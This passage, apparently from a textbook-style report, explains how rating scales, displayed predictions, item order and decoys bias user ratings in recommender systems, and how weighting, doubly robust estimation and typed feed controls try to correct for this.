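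Ratings were higher on scales with fewer options. Among the scales made of faces, the one with two faces produced the highest average rating, followed by three faces and then five. The differences between the five scales were all statistically significant except the one between three faces and the numbers −1, 0 and +1, which both have three options.

Average ratings can rise when a scale goes from five faces to two, even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose ten visitors rate a presentation on five faces, and two choose the top face, six the next one down and two the middle. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average is 0.75. With only two faces, the eight satisfied visitors all choose the happy one. If the two neutral visitors split between the faces, the average rises to 0.9. Where most people are mildly dissatisfied, the same switch would lower the average.

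This may be why the number of options seems to affect ratings differently across studies. On the film sites, two of the scales with the most options had the highest average ratings. Cena and colleagues suggest that the subject matters, or that very short and very long scales both raise ratings. The museum result deserves more weight because people were randomly assigned to scales.

#### Converting one scale to another

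A service that changes its rating scale, or imports ratings from elsewhere, has to convert the old ratings. The obvious method is to convert them proportionally, so two stars out of five, which is a quarter of the way from one star to five, becomes 25 out of 100.

Cena and colleagues asked people to think of films they would give two, three and four stars, and then to rate the same films on eight other scales. On the line that best fits the answers, a two-star film scores about 36 out of 100, a three-star film 57 and a four-star film 77. Converting stars proportionally would therefore make people seem much harsher about bad films than they are.

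The right conversion also depends on who is answering. Israeli participants tended to give lower ratings than Italians when converting two-star and three-star film ratings. Cena and colleagues recommend working out a formula from a sample of the service's own users. Their participants saw the scales in a fixed order, though, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

Differences in scale also make it hard to compare the accuracy of recommender systems. In an experiment that Cena and colleagues describe, Vaz and co-authors converted five-point ratings into three categories (dislike, neutral and like), and prediction errors became smaller. The lecture slides *User preferences* (Charles University, 2022) suggest that scaling may partly explain this. The largest possible error is four points on a five-point scale but two on a three-point scale.

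#### Numbers and colours on the scale

Survey researchers have found that smaller details of a scale can also change answers. Cena and colleagues cite experiments in which average ratings were higher when the bottom of the scale had a negative label, such as −4 instead of 1, perhaps because people were reluctant to choose it. Ratings were also higher when the two ends of a scale had different colours.

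These findings come from general surveys, but there is some evidence that they also apply to ratings of individual items. Gena and Vernero (2023), in *The influence of user personality and rating scale features on rating behaviour*, asked 203 people to rate images online. The scale's colour and number of points both affected the ratings, and the effects depended on traits such as agreeableness and openness to experience. If the effects also vary this way on real services, subtracting the same amount from everyone's rating would not correct the bias.

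### From stars to thumbs at Netflix

Netflix replaced its five-star scale with thumbs in 2017. It said many members were confused about what the stars did. On shopping and review sites, people give stars to inform other customers, and the sites display the average, but Netflix used each member's stars to personalise that member's own suggestions. The company expected people to understand that the system uses thumbs to learn their tastes.

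*Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that Netflix tested thumbs on hundreds of thousands of members in 2016, and that they gave three times as many ratings as with stars. Changing the scale can therefore change which cells of the table O contain an answer, as well as what the answers are. The extra ratings may come from people who rarely used stars, or be for films that members previously hadn't bothered to rate. This could make the sample more representative, but a higher number of ratings doesn't prove that it did.

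Netflix also had doubts about what the stars measured. At a press briefing reported by Variety in March 2017, Todd Yellin, the company's vice-president of product, said that users gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watched the silly films more often. Netflix had come to give behaviour more weight than ratings. But the stars may have been accurate answers to a question about quality, while Netflix wanted to know what people would watch. Or some members may have wanted to change their viewing habits, a possibility that Ekstrand and Willemsen raised.

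Thumbs reduce this confusion by discarding detail. When a member gives a thumbs-up to both a masterpiece and a guilty pleasure, Netflix can't tell which film they thought was better or which one they loved. The loss is greatest in the middle of the scale. The fitted line in Cena and colleagues' conversion study implies that roughly 60% of people would choose a happy face over a sad one for a film they had given three stars. A service with only two options would record about 60 likes and 40 dislikes from 100 people who all thought the film was average.

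More answers can make up for less detail in each. A rating on a five-star scale carries at most 2.3 bits of information, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one. Three thumb ratings could carry more information than one star rating if they are for different films and people use both options often. If nearly every rating is a thumbs-up, each carries very little information.

In April 2022 Netflix restored some of the detail by adding a double thumbs-up, the first change to its rating system since 2017 (The Next Web, *Netflix’s new ‘double thumbs up’ rating isn’t enough for nerds like us*, 2022). Netflix said it had learned that members' feelings "can go beyond a simple like or dislike" (statement reproduced in iClarified, *Netflix Introduces 'Double Thumbs Up' Button*, 2022). The new option lets members distinguish loving a film from liking it, but there is still no button for an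 average film.

Services can also discard detail after collecting it. When Bakhshi and colleagues trained their model on the five-point return question, they counted the top two answers as positive and the bottom two as negative. They left neutral answers out of the training data because including them made the model worse at telling positive answers from negative ones.

### The previous item and the place in the list

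When people rate several items in a row, a rating can shift towards the previous item (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). Charles University's slides summarise a psychological study that found both effects. People tended to give an item a lower rating when it followed one that deserved a very high rating. When two successive items were of similar quality, people tended to give both the same rating.

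Suppose a viewer thinks a thriller is worth three and a half stars, but the site accepts only whole stars. They might give it four after rating a four-star film, because the two seem about as good, but three after a masterpiece, because it seems ordinary by comparison. A sign-up page that puts the thriller after a masterpiece would then lower its average rating, however many people answered.

Evidence from recommender systems is weaker. The runs of high and low ratings that Yang and colleagues found look like assimilation but may have another cause. A service could test for assimilation by randomly ordering the items on a rating page and checking whether an item's ratings depend on which items come before it.

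An answer's position in a list also affects how often people choose it. In an experiment that Cena and colleagues describe, Friedman and co-authors asked students about their attitudes to their college. One version of the form listed the answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the other reversed them. Students agreed significantly more when "strongly agree" came first.

One explanation is that people pay more attention to the left side of a page. Another is that they take the first acceptable answer and stop looking. Yan and Keusch found a similar shift when they reversed a 0-to-10 scale in a telephone survey. People on the telephone can't see a left side, so this result favours the second explanation, though both could apply on a screen.

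Bakhshi and colleagues randomised the order of the answer options in Meta's surveys to guard against bias towards the first option. A person may still favour whichever option comes first, but randomising spreads that advantage evenly across the options, so the bias becomes noise that shrinks as more responses arrive.

Friedman's experiment and the telephone survey concern lists of answers, so applying their results to lists of films is an extrapolation. A new member who scans a row of titles may well pick more from the beginning, but a service usually can't tell from its records how many picks are due to position. Netflix, for instance, places the titles it recommends most strongly at the start of each row, so people might choose them because they come first or because the predictions are good.

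Randomizing the order would separate the effect of liking from the effect of position. Suppose a thriller on the left of the screen gets 200 picks from 1,000 new members, while a comedy on the right gets 100. The service then swaps the two titles for another 1,000 members, and each title gets 150 picks. The left-hand place adds 50 picks for either title. In the same place, the thriller gets 50 more picks than the comedy, so half of its original 100-pick lead came from liking and half from position.

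### A third option that nobody should want

When people choose from a set, the other items in it can change their choice. The best-known case is the decoy effect, also called the attraction effect. A decoy is an option that is worse than one of the others in every respect but not worse than all of them. Here are three imaginary flights:

| Flight | Price | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $200 | 9 hours |
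| Fast | $320 | 6 hours |
| Decoy | $340 | 7 hours |

The decoy costs more than the fast flight and takes longer, so nobody has a reason to book it. It isn't clearly worse than the cheap flight, because it saves two hours. Adding the decoy makes the fast flight easier for travellers to justify, because it is now the only option that beats another on both price and time.

Suppose 100 travellers split evenly between the cheap and fast flights when they see only those two. With the decoy on the page, 40 choose the cheap flight and 60 the fast one. A service that learns from these choices would infer that travellers prefer speed, although neither flight has changed. The shift violates a basic rule of many models of choice, that adding an option should never increase the share of people who choose an existing one.

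In an example from Wikipedia's *Decoy effect*, Dan Ariely offered students three subscriptions to *The Economist*: online only, print only, or both for the same price as print. Nobody chose print only, 16% chose online only and 84% chose both. When he removed the print-only offer, 68% chose online only and 32% chose both.

Mousavi, Adamopoulos and Bockstedt (2023), in *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems*, tested whether decoys work the same way among recommendations. In a randomised laboratory experiment, people saw either personalised or non-personalised recommendations, and some sets of each kind included a decoy. The decoy increased demand for the target, the item it was meant to favour, when the recommendations weren't personalised, but demand for the target fell when they were.

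*The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems* argues that a decoy makes personalised recommendations less effective because people expect more of a system that claims to know their tastes. An obviously inferior suggestion makes them doubt the system's reliability, and therefore its other suggestions. Further experiments supported the main result. *Personalization and the Decoy Effect*, an earlier report by the same team (Mousavi, Bockstedt and Adamopoulos, 2021), describes a controlled experiment with a real film recommender. The decoy again made personalised recommendations less effective, but it did not harm non-personalised ones.

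*No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options* (Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger test in a real market, a flight-comparison site that normally recommended the cheapest and the fastest itinerary at the top of its results. The researchers sometimes added a decoy that was worse than one of these two. Across more than 140,000 searches, the decoy generally changed neither the number of bookings nor the shares of the recommended flights.

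This is hard to reconcile with the laboratory result. The cheapest and fastest itineraries are the same for anyone who runs the same search, so they resemble the non-personalised condition, in which a decoy should have helped. Travellers who spend their own money may compare flights more carefully than participants in an experiment, and they could scroll past the recommended options to many others. In two papers in a 2014 issue of the *Journal of Marketing Research*, researchers had already challenged how robust the general decoy effect is.

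The decoy effect is well known from consumer research but not yet well established in recommenders. Decoys are also easier to make with flights than with films, because a flight that is slower and more expensive than another is worse for nearly everyone, while few films are worse than another in every respect that viewers care about.

### Rating one item or choosing between two

A service can avoid rating scales by showing two items and asking which one the user prefers. The user doesn't have to decide whether a film deserves three stars or four, and it doesn't matter whether they rate generously or harshly. Matrix factorisation corrects for constant harshness through its user offset, but not for a user who becomes harsher halfway through a session. Direct comparison avoids this problem because the user applies the same standard to both films.

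A comparison doesn't show how much a user likes either item. If Ruth, the imaginary horror fan, has to choose between two romances, she can pick the one she dislikes less, and her answer will look the same as that of someone who loves one and likes the other. The service could use her answer to rank the romances, but not to work out that it should show her neither. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, reaching 4,950 for 100 items.

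Presentation also affects comparisons. The item on the left may have an advantage, and a film's chance of being chosen depends on which film it is paired with. The method of asking can also change the answer, as the preference reversals at the casino showed.

In *Simple Surveys*, Sengupta, Srebro and Evans (2019) compared yes-or-no questions, a five-point scale, a slider and choices between pairs. Online workers judged 100 items on one of three subjects: the safety of streets in Google Street View, the appeal of artworks or the funniness of animal clips. Between 46 and 50 people used each method for each subject. The researchers fitted a matrix factorisation model to 80 of each person's answers, then tested how well it predicted 20 choices the same person made between pairs.

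| Method | Predicting one person's choices | Predicting the group's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Worst | Among the best |
| Five-point scale | Middle | Middle |
| Slider | Best | Among the best |
| Choice between two | Middle | Worst |

With all 80 slider ratings, the model wrongly predicted only 15% of individual choices between animal clips. But the slider took 40% to 80% longer than the other methods. People took six to eight seconds for each of their first slider ratings, compared with three or four seconds for any other kind of question.

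Yes-or-no answers hide differences among the things a person likes, but those differences matter less in an average over many people. If 45 of 50 people find one clip funny and 20 find another funny, we can rank the clips without knowing how funny each person found them. Paired comparisons may have done poorly at group predictions partly because there were too few of them. Fifty people who each make 80 comparisons provide 4,000, less than one for every possible pair.

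Predictions for artworks improved steadily as people answered more questions, while gains for streets and clips tapered off. Sengupta and colleagues suggest that people were discovering their taste in art during the survey rather than revealing one they already had. Some participants wrote to ask for details of the paintings. If that suggestion is right, the questions helped form the preferences the researchers were trying to measure, whichever method they used.

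Sengupta and colleagues conclude that choices between pairs would serve Netflix's customers better than thumbs, which were the worst guide to individual taste. The experiment supports this for equal numbers of answers, although the test also consisted of choices between pairs, which may have favoured that method. But Netflix members gave three times as many thumbs as stars, while the workers in the experiment were paid to answer every question. A fairer test for a streaming service would give random groups of members thumbs or pairs, let them answer as often as they liked, and compare how well each set of answers predicted which films they later enjoyed.

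## What statistical correction can and cannot repair

Selection bias makes some kinds of report too rare, and inverse propensity weighting can restore their share. Presentation bias needs a different remedy because it changes the reports themselves. Weighting changes only how much each report counts, so a service that gives an inflated rating a weight of 50 also counts the inflation 50 times.

### Perfect weights on altered reports

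The listener with 100 songs would give 10 of them five stars, 30 three stars and 60 one star, for a true average of 2.0. Suppose the service now displays a predicted rating beside each song. The prediction is one star too high, except for the loved songs, where it is five stars because the scale ends there. If reported ratings rise by 0.35 stars for each star of difference between the prediction and the true rating, as in the joke experiment, the neutral songs get 3.35 on average and the disliked songs 1.35, while the loved songs stay at five.

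| Songs | Average report | Expected ratings | Weight | Weighted stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 loved | 5 | 5 | 2 | 50 |
| 30 neutral | 3.35 | 3 | 10 | 100.5 |
| 60 disliked | 1.35 | 1.2 | 50 | 81 |
| Total | | 9.2 | | 231.5 |

The weights are exactly right, but the estimate is 2.315 stars instead of 2.0. Removing the shift from the reports without weighting them would be worse in this case, because the selection is so severe:

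| Repair | Estimated average |
|---|---|
| None | 3.99 |
| Shift removed from the reports | 3.83 |
| Weights | 2.32 |
| Both | 2.00 |

Weighting also increases the effect of the display. The altered reports raise the average by 0.16 stars before weighting and by 0.315 stars afterwards, because the loved songs, whose reports the display did not change, make up more than half of the raw ratings but only a tenth of the weighted ones.

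### What weighting assumes

Even when every report is accurate, weighting works only if three conditions hold. Every cell of the table must have some chance of containing a report, the service must know those chances or estimate them well, and there must be no unrecorded cause that affects both whether people answer and what they like.

Schnabel and colleagues assume that every propensity is above zero. Real services never show most users most of the catalogue, and a sign-up list without horror gives every horror fan a propensity of zero for that question. Suppose the listener never hears 20 of the disliked songs. The other 80 songs contribute 180 weighted stars on average. The right answer is still 2.0, but the service cannot work that out from the ratings. Dividing by 100 gives 1.8, as if the unheard songs were worth no stars, and dividing by 80 gives 2.25, as if they were like the rest.

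Propensities above zero can still be wrong. If the service estimates that the listener rates 4% of disliked songs when the true figure is 2%, it will give those ratings a weight of 25 instead of 50. It will then count 60 disliked songs as 30 and estimate an average of 1.7. In simulations by Schnabel and colleagues, weighting never did worse than no weighting, even with very poor propensity estimates. They argue that the estimates only need to be better than assuming all propensities are equal.

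That result is encouraging, but the simulation matched the method's assumption that the chance of a rating depends only on the number of stars. The method also needed a sample of ratings for randomly chosen items, which most services don't have. Without one, estimated propensities are noisy and skewed, as Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021) point out in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*.

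The third condition fails when there is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both whether people answer and how much they like the item. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of people who pick films by directors they like and then tend to enjoy them. Suppose 100 fans of a director would give a film five stars and 100 other people would give it two, so the true average is 3.5. If only 40 of the fans and 10 of the others rate it, their ratings average 4.4.

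If the service has no data on who the fans are, it estimates the same propensity, 0.25, for all 200 people. Every rating then gets a weight of 4, which leaves the average at 4.4. The 0.25 matches the service's records, but the true propensities are 0.4 for fans and 0.1 for everyone else. Wang and colleagues note that nobody can check from the data whether a service has measured every confounder.

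### Large weights and clipping

Weighting also makes estimates less stable. Each disliked song that the listener rates adds half a star to the estimated average, because its one-star rating is multiplied by a weight of 50 and divided by 100 songs. If the listener decides about each song independently, the estimate for one such listener has a standard deviation of 0.75 stars. The disliked songs cause more than half of the variance, although they receive only about one in eight of the ratings.

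Engineers often clip the largest weights, as Google did with its satisfaction surveys. Here is the effect if the service caps the weights at 20, with "typical error" meaning the root-mean-square error:

| Weights | Average estimate | Typical error, one listener | Typical error, average of 1,000 listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Capped at 20 | 1.64 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

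With one listener, clipping helps slightly because it makes the estimate vary less. But it also undercounts disliked songs, and averaging over more listeners doesn't remove that bias. Schnabel and colleagues explain more generally that overestimating very small propensities adds some bias but can still be worthwhile if it makes the estimates steady enough to compensate.

A milder remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cells. In one simulation by Schnabel and colleagues, this cut the standard deviation of an estimated prediction error from 0.031 to 0.012 stars and added almost no bias, but it did not make their estimates of ranking quality more stable.

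Jadidinejad and colleagues sort the ratings into groups with similar estimated propensities and take the groups into account when they compare models, instead of weighting each rating individually. This makes the comparison less sensitive to errors in any one propensity. They found that a small minority of heavily promoted items could reverse the result that the rest of the data supported. Compared with the standard test, their method produced a ranking of models that agreed better with the ranking from random items, by 14% on the Yahoo songs and 40% on the coats.

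### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation combines weighting with a model's guesses about the missing ratings. If G is the guess for a cell, the estimate of the average liking is:

Estimate = (1/N) × Σ [G + O × (Y − G) / P]

The service starts with a guess for every song, rated or not. For each song with a rating, it calculates how far off the guess was and weights that difference to stand for similar songs without ratings. If the propensities are right, the weighted differences cancel out errors in the guesses on average. If the guesses are right, the differences are zero and the weights don't matter. Researchers usually apply the same formula to a model's prediction errors, which they then train the model to reduce.

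Suppose a model guesses 4 stars for the loved songs, 3 for the neutral ones and 1.5 for the disliked ones. The guesses alone average 2.2. The next table compares the methods when the propensities are right and when the service assumes the listener rates disliked songs twice as often as they actually do.

| Method | Average estimate, right propensities | Standard deviation, right propensities | Average estimate, wrong propensities |
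|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.70 |
| Doubly robust, rough guesses | 2.00 | 0.27 | 2.15 |
| Doubly robust, perfect guesses | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

Rough guesses reduce the variation by almost two-thirds because the large weights now multiply small differences instead of whole ratings. But when the guesses and the propensities are both wrong, as they usually are to some extent, the estimate is biased. Doubly robust estimation also doesn't help with presentation bias because it corrects the guesses towards the reports. The altered reports in the first example would again give 2.315.

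### Methods for hidden confounders

*Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes sensitivity analysis as one response to hidden confounders. Engineers assume that the true weights lie within some range of the estimated ones, then train a model to do well in the worst case within that range. In the example of the director's fans, the service gave every rating a weight of 4. If it let each weight vary from 2 to 10, the film's average could be anywhere from 3.3 to 4.9 stars. Those averages include the true 3.5, but the service has to choose how wide a range of weights to allow.

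Earlier methods used the same range for every user and item, but *PUID* (Li, 2026) estimates a separate range for each pair. It narrows the range when the recorded information predicts well whether a user will interact with an item, on the assumption that hidden causes then have little influence. Li tested the method on the Yahoo songs, the coats and KuaiRec, a short-video dataset. The scores below measure how well each method ranks the top items, where 1 is perfect.

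| Method | Yahoo songs | Coats | KuaiRec videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.543 | 0.592 | 0.662 |
| Weighting | 0.553 | 0.600 | 0.668 |
| Doubly robust | 0.574 | 0.609 | 0.674 |
| Weighting with Li's ranges | 0.574 | 0.618 | 0.670 |
| Doubly robust with Li's ranges | 0.575 | 0.617 | 0.652 |

Li's ranges improved plain weighting on all three datasets. When added to doubly robust estimation, they made almost no difference for songs, helped slightly for coats and lowered the score for videos. The video result improved from 0.747 to 0.768 on another measure, the chance that a video the user likes ranks above a disliked one. Li acknowledges there is no theoretical guarantee that protecting a model against hidden confounders will make its predictions more accurate. Hidden confounders may still be important despite the small gains, since the method may fail to capture them.

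Wang and colleagues look for signs of hidden causes in the films people watch. They first model which films each user is likely to come across, then include that estimate when they predict ratings. In their example, an American film enthusiast mostly watches westerns but has enjoyed two Korean dramas, which are hard to find where she lives. A standard model gives the dramas little weight because she watched only two. The adjusted model accounts for how few chances she had to see such films, and recommends more of them.

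This approach works only for causes that influence many choices. A shared taste for a director leaves a pattern across several films, but a friend's tip about a single film does not. Other methods use a small set of ratings for randomly chosen items to adjust a model trained on ordinary data. Li describes the experiments needed to collect such ratings as costly and sometimes ethically difficult.

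### What ratings of random items measure

Researchers often treat ratings of randomly assigned items as a gold standard. Wang and colleagues explain why by framing recommendation as a question about an intervention, namely how a user would rate a film if "forced" to watch it. If every user rates a random set of films, researchers can answer that question by averaging the ratings, without using propensities.

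But most services let people choose what to watch. Suppose Ruth, the imaginary horror fan, is in the mood for a frightening film on half of her evenings. She would give a certain film five stars on those evenings and three on the others. If she watches it only when she is in the mood, her ratings will average five. If a researcher assigns it to her on random evenings, they will average four.

Both averages are accurate. A service that plays the next film automatically needs the four, but one that offers Ruth a list needs something closer to the five, because she can skip horror on evenings when she doesn't want it. Weighting can't turn one average into the other without ratings from the evenings when she would not have chosen the film. The table Y has only one cell for Ruth and the film, so it can't show the difference.

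Choosing something might also change how much people enjoy it. Someone who picked a film may be more patient with a slow start than someone who didn't choose it, or more disappointed if it turns out badly. The existing datasets can't settle this. Yahoo's listeners rated songs similarly in the study and in normal use, which suggests any difference is modest, but the comparison covers only songs they had already chosen to rate. The coat experiment can't settle it either, because people judged the coats in a simulated shop and never wore them.

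In a better test, people would privately rank several films. A randomly selected half would then choose a film, and the rest would be assigned one. Some people in the assigned group would happen to get their favourite. Comparing their ratings with those of people who chose their favourite would show whether choosing a film affects how people rate it.

Ratings of randomly chosen items are still the best available check on bias from users choosing what to rate. They don't correct for people who refuse to take part, or for a display that changes the answers. They are also scarce, partly because users would not put up with a stream of irrelevant suggestions, as Jadidinejad and colleagues note. The Yahoo set has 54,000 ratings of random songs, and the coat set has only 4,640 of random coats.

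When no such ratings exist, Wang and colleagues calculate a model's error for each film and then average across films. This stops popular films from dominating the result, but each film's error still comes only from people who chose to rate it.

### Repairing altered reports

The simplest way to prevent a predicted rating from altering a user's own is to withhold it until the user has rated the item. Removing the number only from the rating page isn't enough, because a number people saw before a television episode still shifted the ratings they gave afterwards. A service can still recommend films without showing scores, since Adomavicius and colleagues found no discernible bias from lists of top recommendations without scores. But users lose some information that could help them choose, and withholding scores doesn't correct ratings the service has already collected.

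A service that wants to keep its predictions visible can measure their effect by randomly raising or lowering some of them. If reports move by a fraction *s* of the difference between the prediction, P, and the true liking, Y, the service can undo the shift:

R = Y + *s* × (P − Y), so Y = (R − *s* × P) / (1 − *s*)

If *s* is 0.35, a drama worth 3 stars but shown with a predicted rating of 4.5 would get an average reported rating of 3.525. The formula converts this back to 3. In the example with 100 songs, applying the formula and then the weights would give exactly 2.0.

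The correction works for averages but can distort individual ratings. In the joke experiment, some people showed no sign of following the predictions. If one of them saw the predicted 4.5 and gave the drama an honest 3, the formula would lower their rating to about 2.2. Dividing by 0.65 also makes random errors in the reported ratings about 50% larger.

Deliberately false predictions also have a drawback. In *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*, Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2022) found in simulations that altering predictions for even a few items for a short time had lasting effects on what users consumed. The service can avoid this by hiding predictions from a random group of users, but it would then have to compare the groups film by film, because upward and downward shifts can cancel out in the overall average.

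#### Using only stored ratings

Removing the shift from old ratings is much harder when nobody varied the display. Suppose a film was shown with a predicted rating of five stars, and its ratings average 3.7. People may have thought it was worth 3.7 and ignored the display, or they may have thought it was worth three and moved 35% of the way towards five. The stored numbers are the same in both cases. The later journal version of *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* reports that relying only on past ratings is unlikely to work, and proposes two methods that use extra information a platform could collect.

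The error rates that Li and colleagues use to separate true preferences from ratings offer another approach. Suppose 60 of 100 people like a film, 20% of those who like something report that they don't, and 10% of those who dislike something report that they like it. The service then receives 48 + 4 = 52 positive reports. If it knows the error rates, it can recover the true share:

True share = (0.52 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 0.60

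Li and colleagues estimate the error rates by assuming that the data include at least one case where the user certainly likes the item and one where they certainly don't. If even the surest match gets a positive report only 80% of the time, the other 20% of reports must be errors.

They tested the method on completed MovieLens data, hiding some ratings selectively and flipping others at the two rates above. They then tried to estimate how inaccurate a set of predictions was. The results for one set were:

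| Correction | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Weighting only | 11.0% |
| Estimated error rates only | 8.7% |
| Weighting and estimated error rates | 6.0% |
| Weighting and known error rates | 1.3% |

Using both corrections worked better than using either alone for all six sets of predictions in the experiment. The drop from 6.0% to 1.3% shows how important it is to know the error rates.

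However, the method assumes that the false positive and false negative rates are the same for every user and item, which is how the researchers created the errors. A high displayed prediction should produce more false positives and fewer false negatives for that film, and a low one should do the opposite, so the method suits careless answers better than answers influenced by the display.

### How errors enter the next round of training

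A service that trains on uncorrected ratings carries their errors into its next predictions, which then influence more ratings. Adomavicius and colleagues ask whether these errors accumulate or the system gradually corrects them. A simple calculation suggests that the answer depends on the direction of the error.

Suppose a service predicts four stars for a film worth two and recommends it widely. Viewers give it 2.7 on average, because seeing the prediction raises their ratings by 35% of the two-star error. If the service retrains on those ratings, it predicts 2.7, and the next viewers give about 2.2. The error shrinks, but more slowly than it would if people rated independently.

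Now suppose the service predicts two stars for a film worth four. It doesn't recommend the film, so few people watch it and the service gets almost no new ratings to correct the mistake. Selection bias can therefore stop the service from correcting predictions that are too low, whereas presentation bias slows correction when predictions are too high.

Zhou and colleagues simulated the cycle over time, using the prediction errors a system makes in normal operation. Biased ratings made later predictions less accurate, and users ended up with less relevant and less diverse items. A large bias did disproportionately more harm than a small one. The harm was greater for less popular items, perhaps because they had fewer ratings to outweigh an early error. In an earlier simulation, described in *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2022), accuracy and diversity also fell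 over time when people relied heavily on recommendations.

Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2022), in *The Bandwagon Effect*, studied a simpler loop, in which each user sees the average of all previous ratings. They simulated an item that 40% of people like. Each user's chance of giving a positive rating was a weighted mix of that 40% and the average so far. For later users, the average had up to 40% of the weight in the weak version and up to 90% in the strong version. The table shows how many ratings it took before the middle 90% of 1,000 simulated runs were close to the true 40%.

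| Influence of the average | Within 5 percentage points | Within 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fewer than 300 | About 8,000 |
| Weak | More than 1,000 | More than 33,000 |
| Strong | More than a million | Not reached |

The weak version is closer to the joke experiment's shift of 0.35 stars per star, so the slowdown is probably severalfold rather than endless. But many items never receive even 1,000 ratings.

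Knyazev and Oosterhuis argue that the influence of displayed ratings on later ones is not a statistical bias. In their model, early ratings can be too high or too low, and the average across all 1,000 runs is correct. But a service has only one history for each item, and if the first few ratings are too high, the displayed average will pull later ones up. Knyazev and Oosterhuis also describe a music experiment by Salganik and co-authors in which separate groups saw only their own group's download counts for the same 48 songs. The final rankings varied widely between groups, except for the very best and worst songs.

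Separate groups can also help to measure how strongly people follow the average rating. Knyazev and Oosterhuis simulated 20 groups of 100 users and estimated this influence from the differences between the groups. Their estimate for later users was 67%, while the true figure was 90%. Correcting the ratings with this estimate reached the right answer only moderately faster than taking a plain average. Correcting them with the true figure worked much better but still did not fully undo the slowdown.

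## Feed controls and typed instructions

Several of the biases described so far arise because the service decides what to ask about and which answers people can give. When users type an instruction, they make both decisions themselves. A viewer can ask for "ghost stories, but nothing gory" without seeing a star scale, a list of genres or a predicted rating. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) presents typed instructions as a way to make feeds reflect people's conscious goals as well as their habits. Typed instructions can also be more precise than a button. As *Shape Your Feed* (2026) points out, pressing "Show less" doesn't reveal whether someone dislikes a post's topic, its creator or its tone.

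But people still have to find the control and think of something to ask for. The system often shows them a list of topics first, then converts their words into terms it can use. So selection and presentation can still influence what the system learns.

### The controls in late 2026

By the end of 2026, several large services let users state their wishes directly:

- **Facebook** has accepted typed requests for its main feed and for Reels since October 2026. In the announcement quoted by Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, Meta says that language models interpret the requests and that recommendations adapt within the same session. When someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked, as Hutchinson reported.
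- **Instagram** shows users the topics it thinks they like most and lets them add or remove topics. This began with Reels in December 2025 and reached the main feed in June 2026. In a post reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said the company was working on requests for people, moods and types of content. At the time, users could not ask for more posts from accounts they followed, according to Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*.
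- **Threads**, Meta's text-based network, lets users publish a request that begins "Dear Algo". It lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. A newer option keeps the request private and lets the user choose one, three or seven days, as Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* explains.
- **TikTok** has sliders for topics and filters for keywords. AI Directory gives the example of a filter for "remodeling" that also blocks "renovation". TikTok says its topic controls do not eliminate a subject entirely, according to Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*.

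Princeton researchers are building Bonsai, which creates feeds from users' written descriptions. Princeton Engineering's *What happens when social media users take back control?* (2026) contrasts this research with feeds designed to keep people engaged.

### One request, step by step

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of how such a control works, describing a system Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. Suppose Ruth, the imaginary horror fan, opens her Instagram settings.

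1. She sees a list of interests. A language model has proposed them from her recent activity, and the system has dropped those with too little support in her history. Horror isn't on the list, so she types "classic horror films".
2. The system converts her text into a standard label and checks it against Meta's content rules. If it rejects the request, she sees an error message.
3. It stores the accepted request separately from the interests it has inferred, so that later inferences can't overwrite it.
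4. It searches for videos that match the label, using rewordings based on her profile, and for videos with similar content. If she had watched horror before, it would also look for videos that appeal to people who watched the same ones. The results join the videos that the recommender would have considered anyway.
5. The usual ranking, which relies heavily on behaviour, scores all the candidates. For a limited time, the system gives videos that match her request a boost, and it can reserve a few of the top places for them.
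6. The system counts how many matching videos she sees. It holds them back if there are too many and looks for more if there are too few.
7. Her reactions become part of her viewing history, from which the recommender learns as usual.

*Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta has described the temporary boost on Facebook too. The boost gives a new interest a chance to compete with older ones backed by months of viewing. Once it ends, Ruth's request is still saved, but what she sees depends more on how she reacted to the first horror videos.

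### Who asks, and what they think to ask for

Selection begins when people decide whether to open the settings. Those who never do get a feed based on their behaviour. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, therefore argues that better controls can't replace safe defaults. Meta AI noted in 2022 that people used Facebook's older "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons far less than the Like button. Researchers can still only infer how people who type instructions differ from those who don't.

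This kind of selection does less harm than nonresponse in a survey whose answers train a model for everyone. Ruth's request mainly changes her own feed, so her feed doesn't get worse if other horror fans make no requests. The problem would return if Meta counted requests to find out what its users want in general, because the count would leave out everyone who had never made one.

People who do open the settings may not think of everything they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu et al., 2026) reports that users often fail to foresee gaps and edge cases when they define a feed. Someone who asks for "news about my city" may not have considered whether that includes reports of every burglary. The paper introduces an interview that helps people find such gaps, much as the draft-editing sliders offered changes people would not have thought to request.

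A blank box still has an advantage over a sign-up list that leaves out horror, because Ruth can name any topic she likes. But some topics come to mind more easily than others, so people may be more likely to mention whatever annoyed them that morning than an interest they haven't thought about for a year. This is plausible, but these studies don't measure how much it skews requests on a working social network.

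### Editing a list that the system wrote

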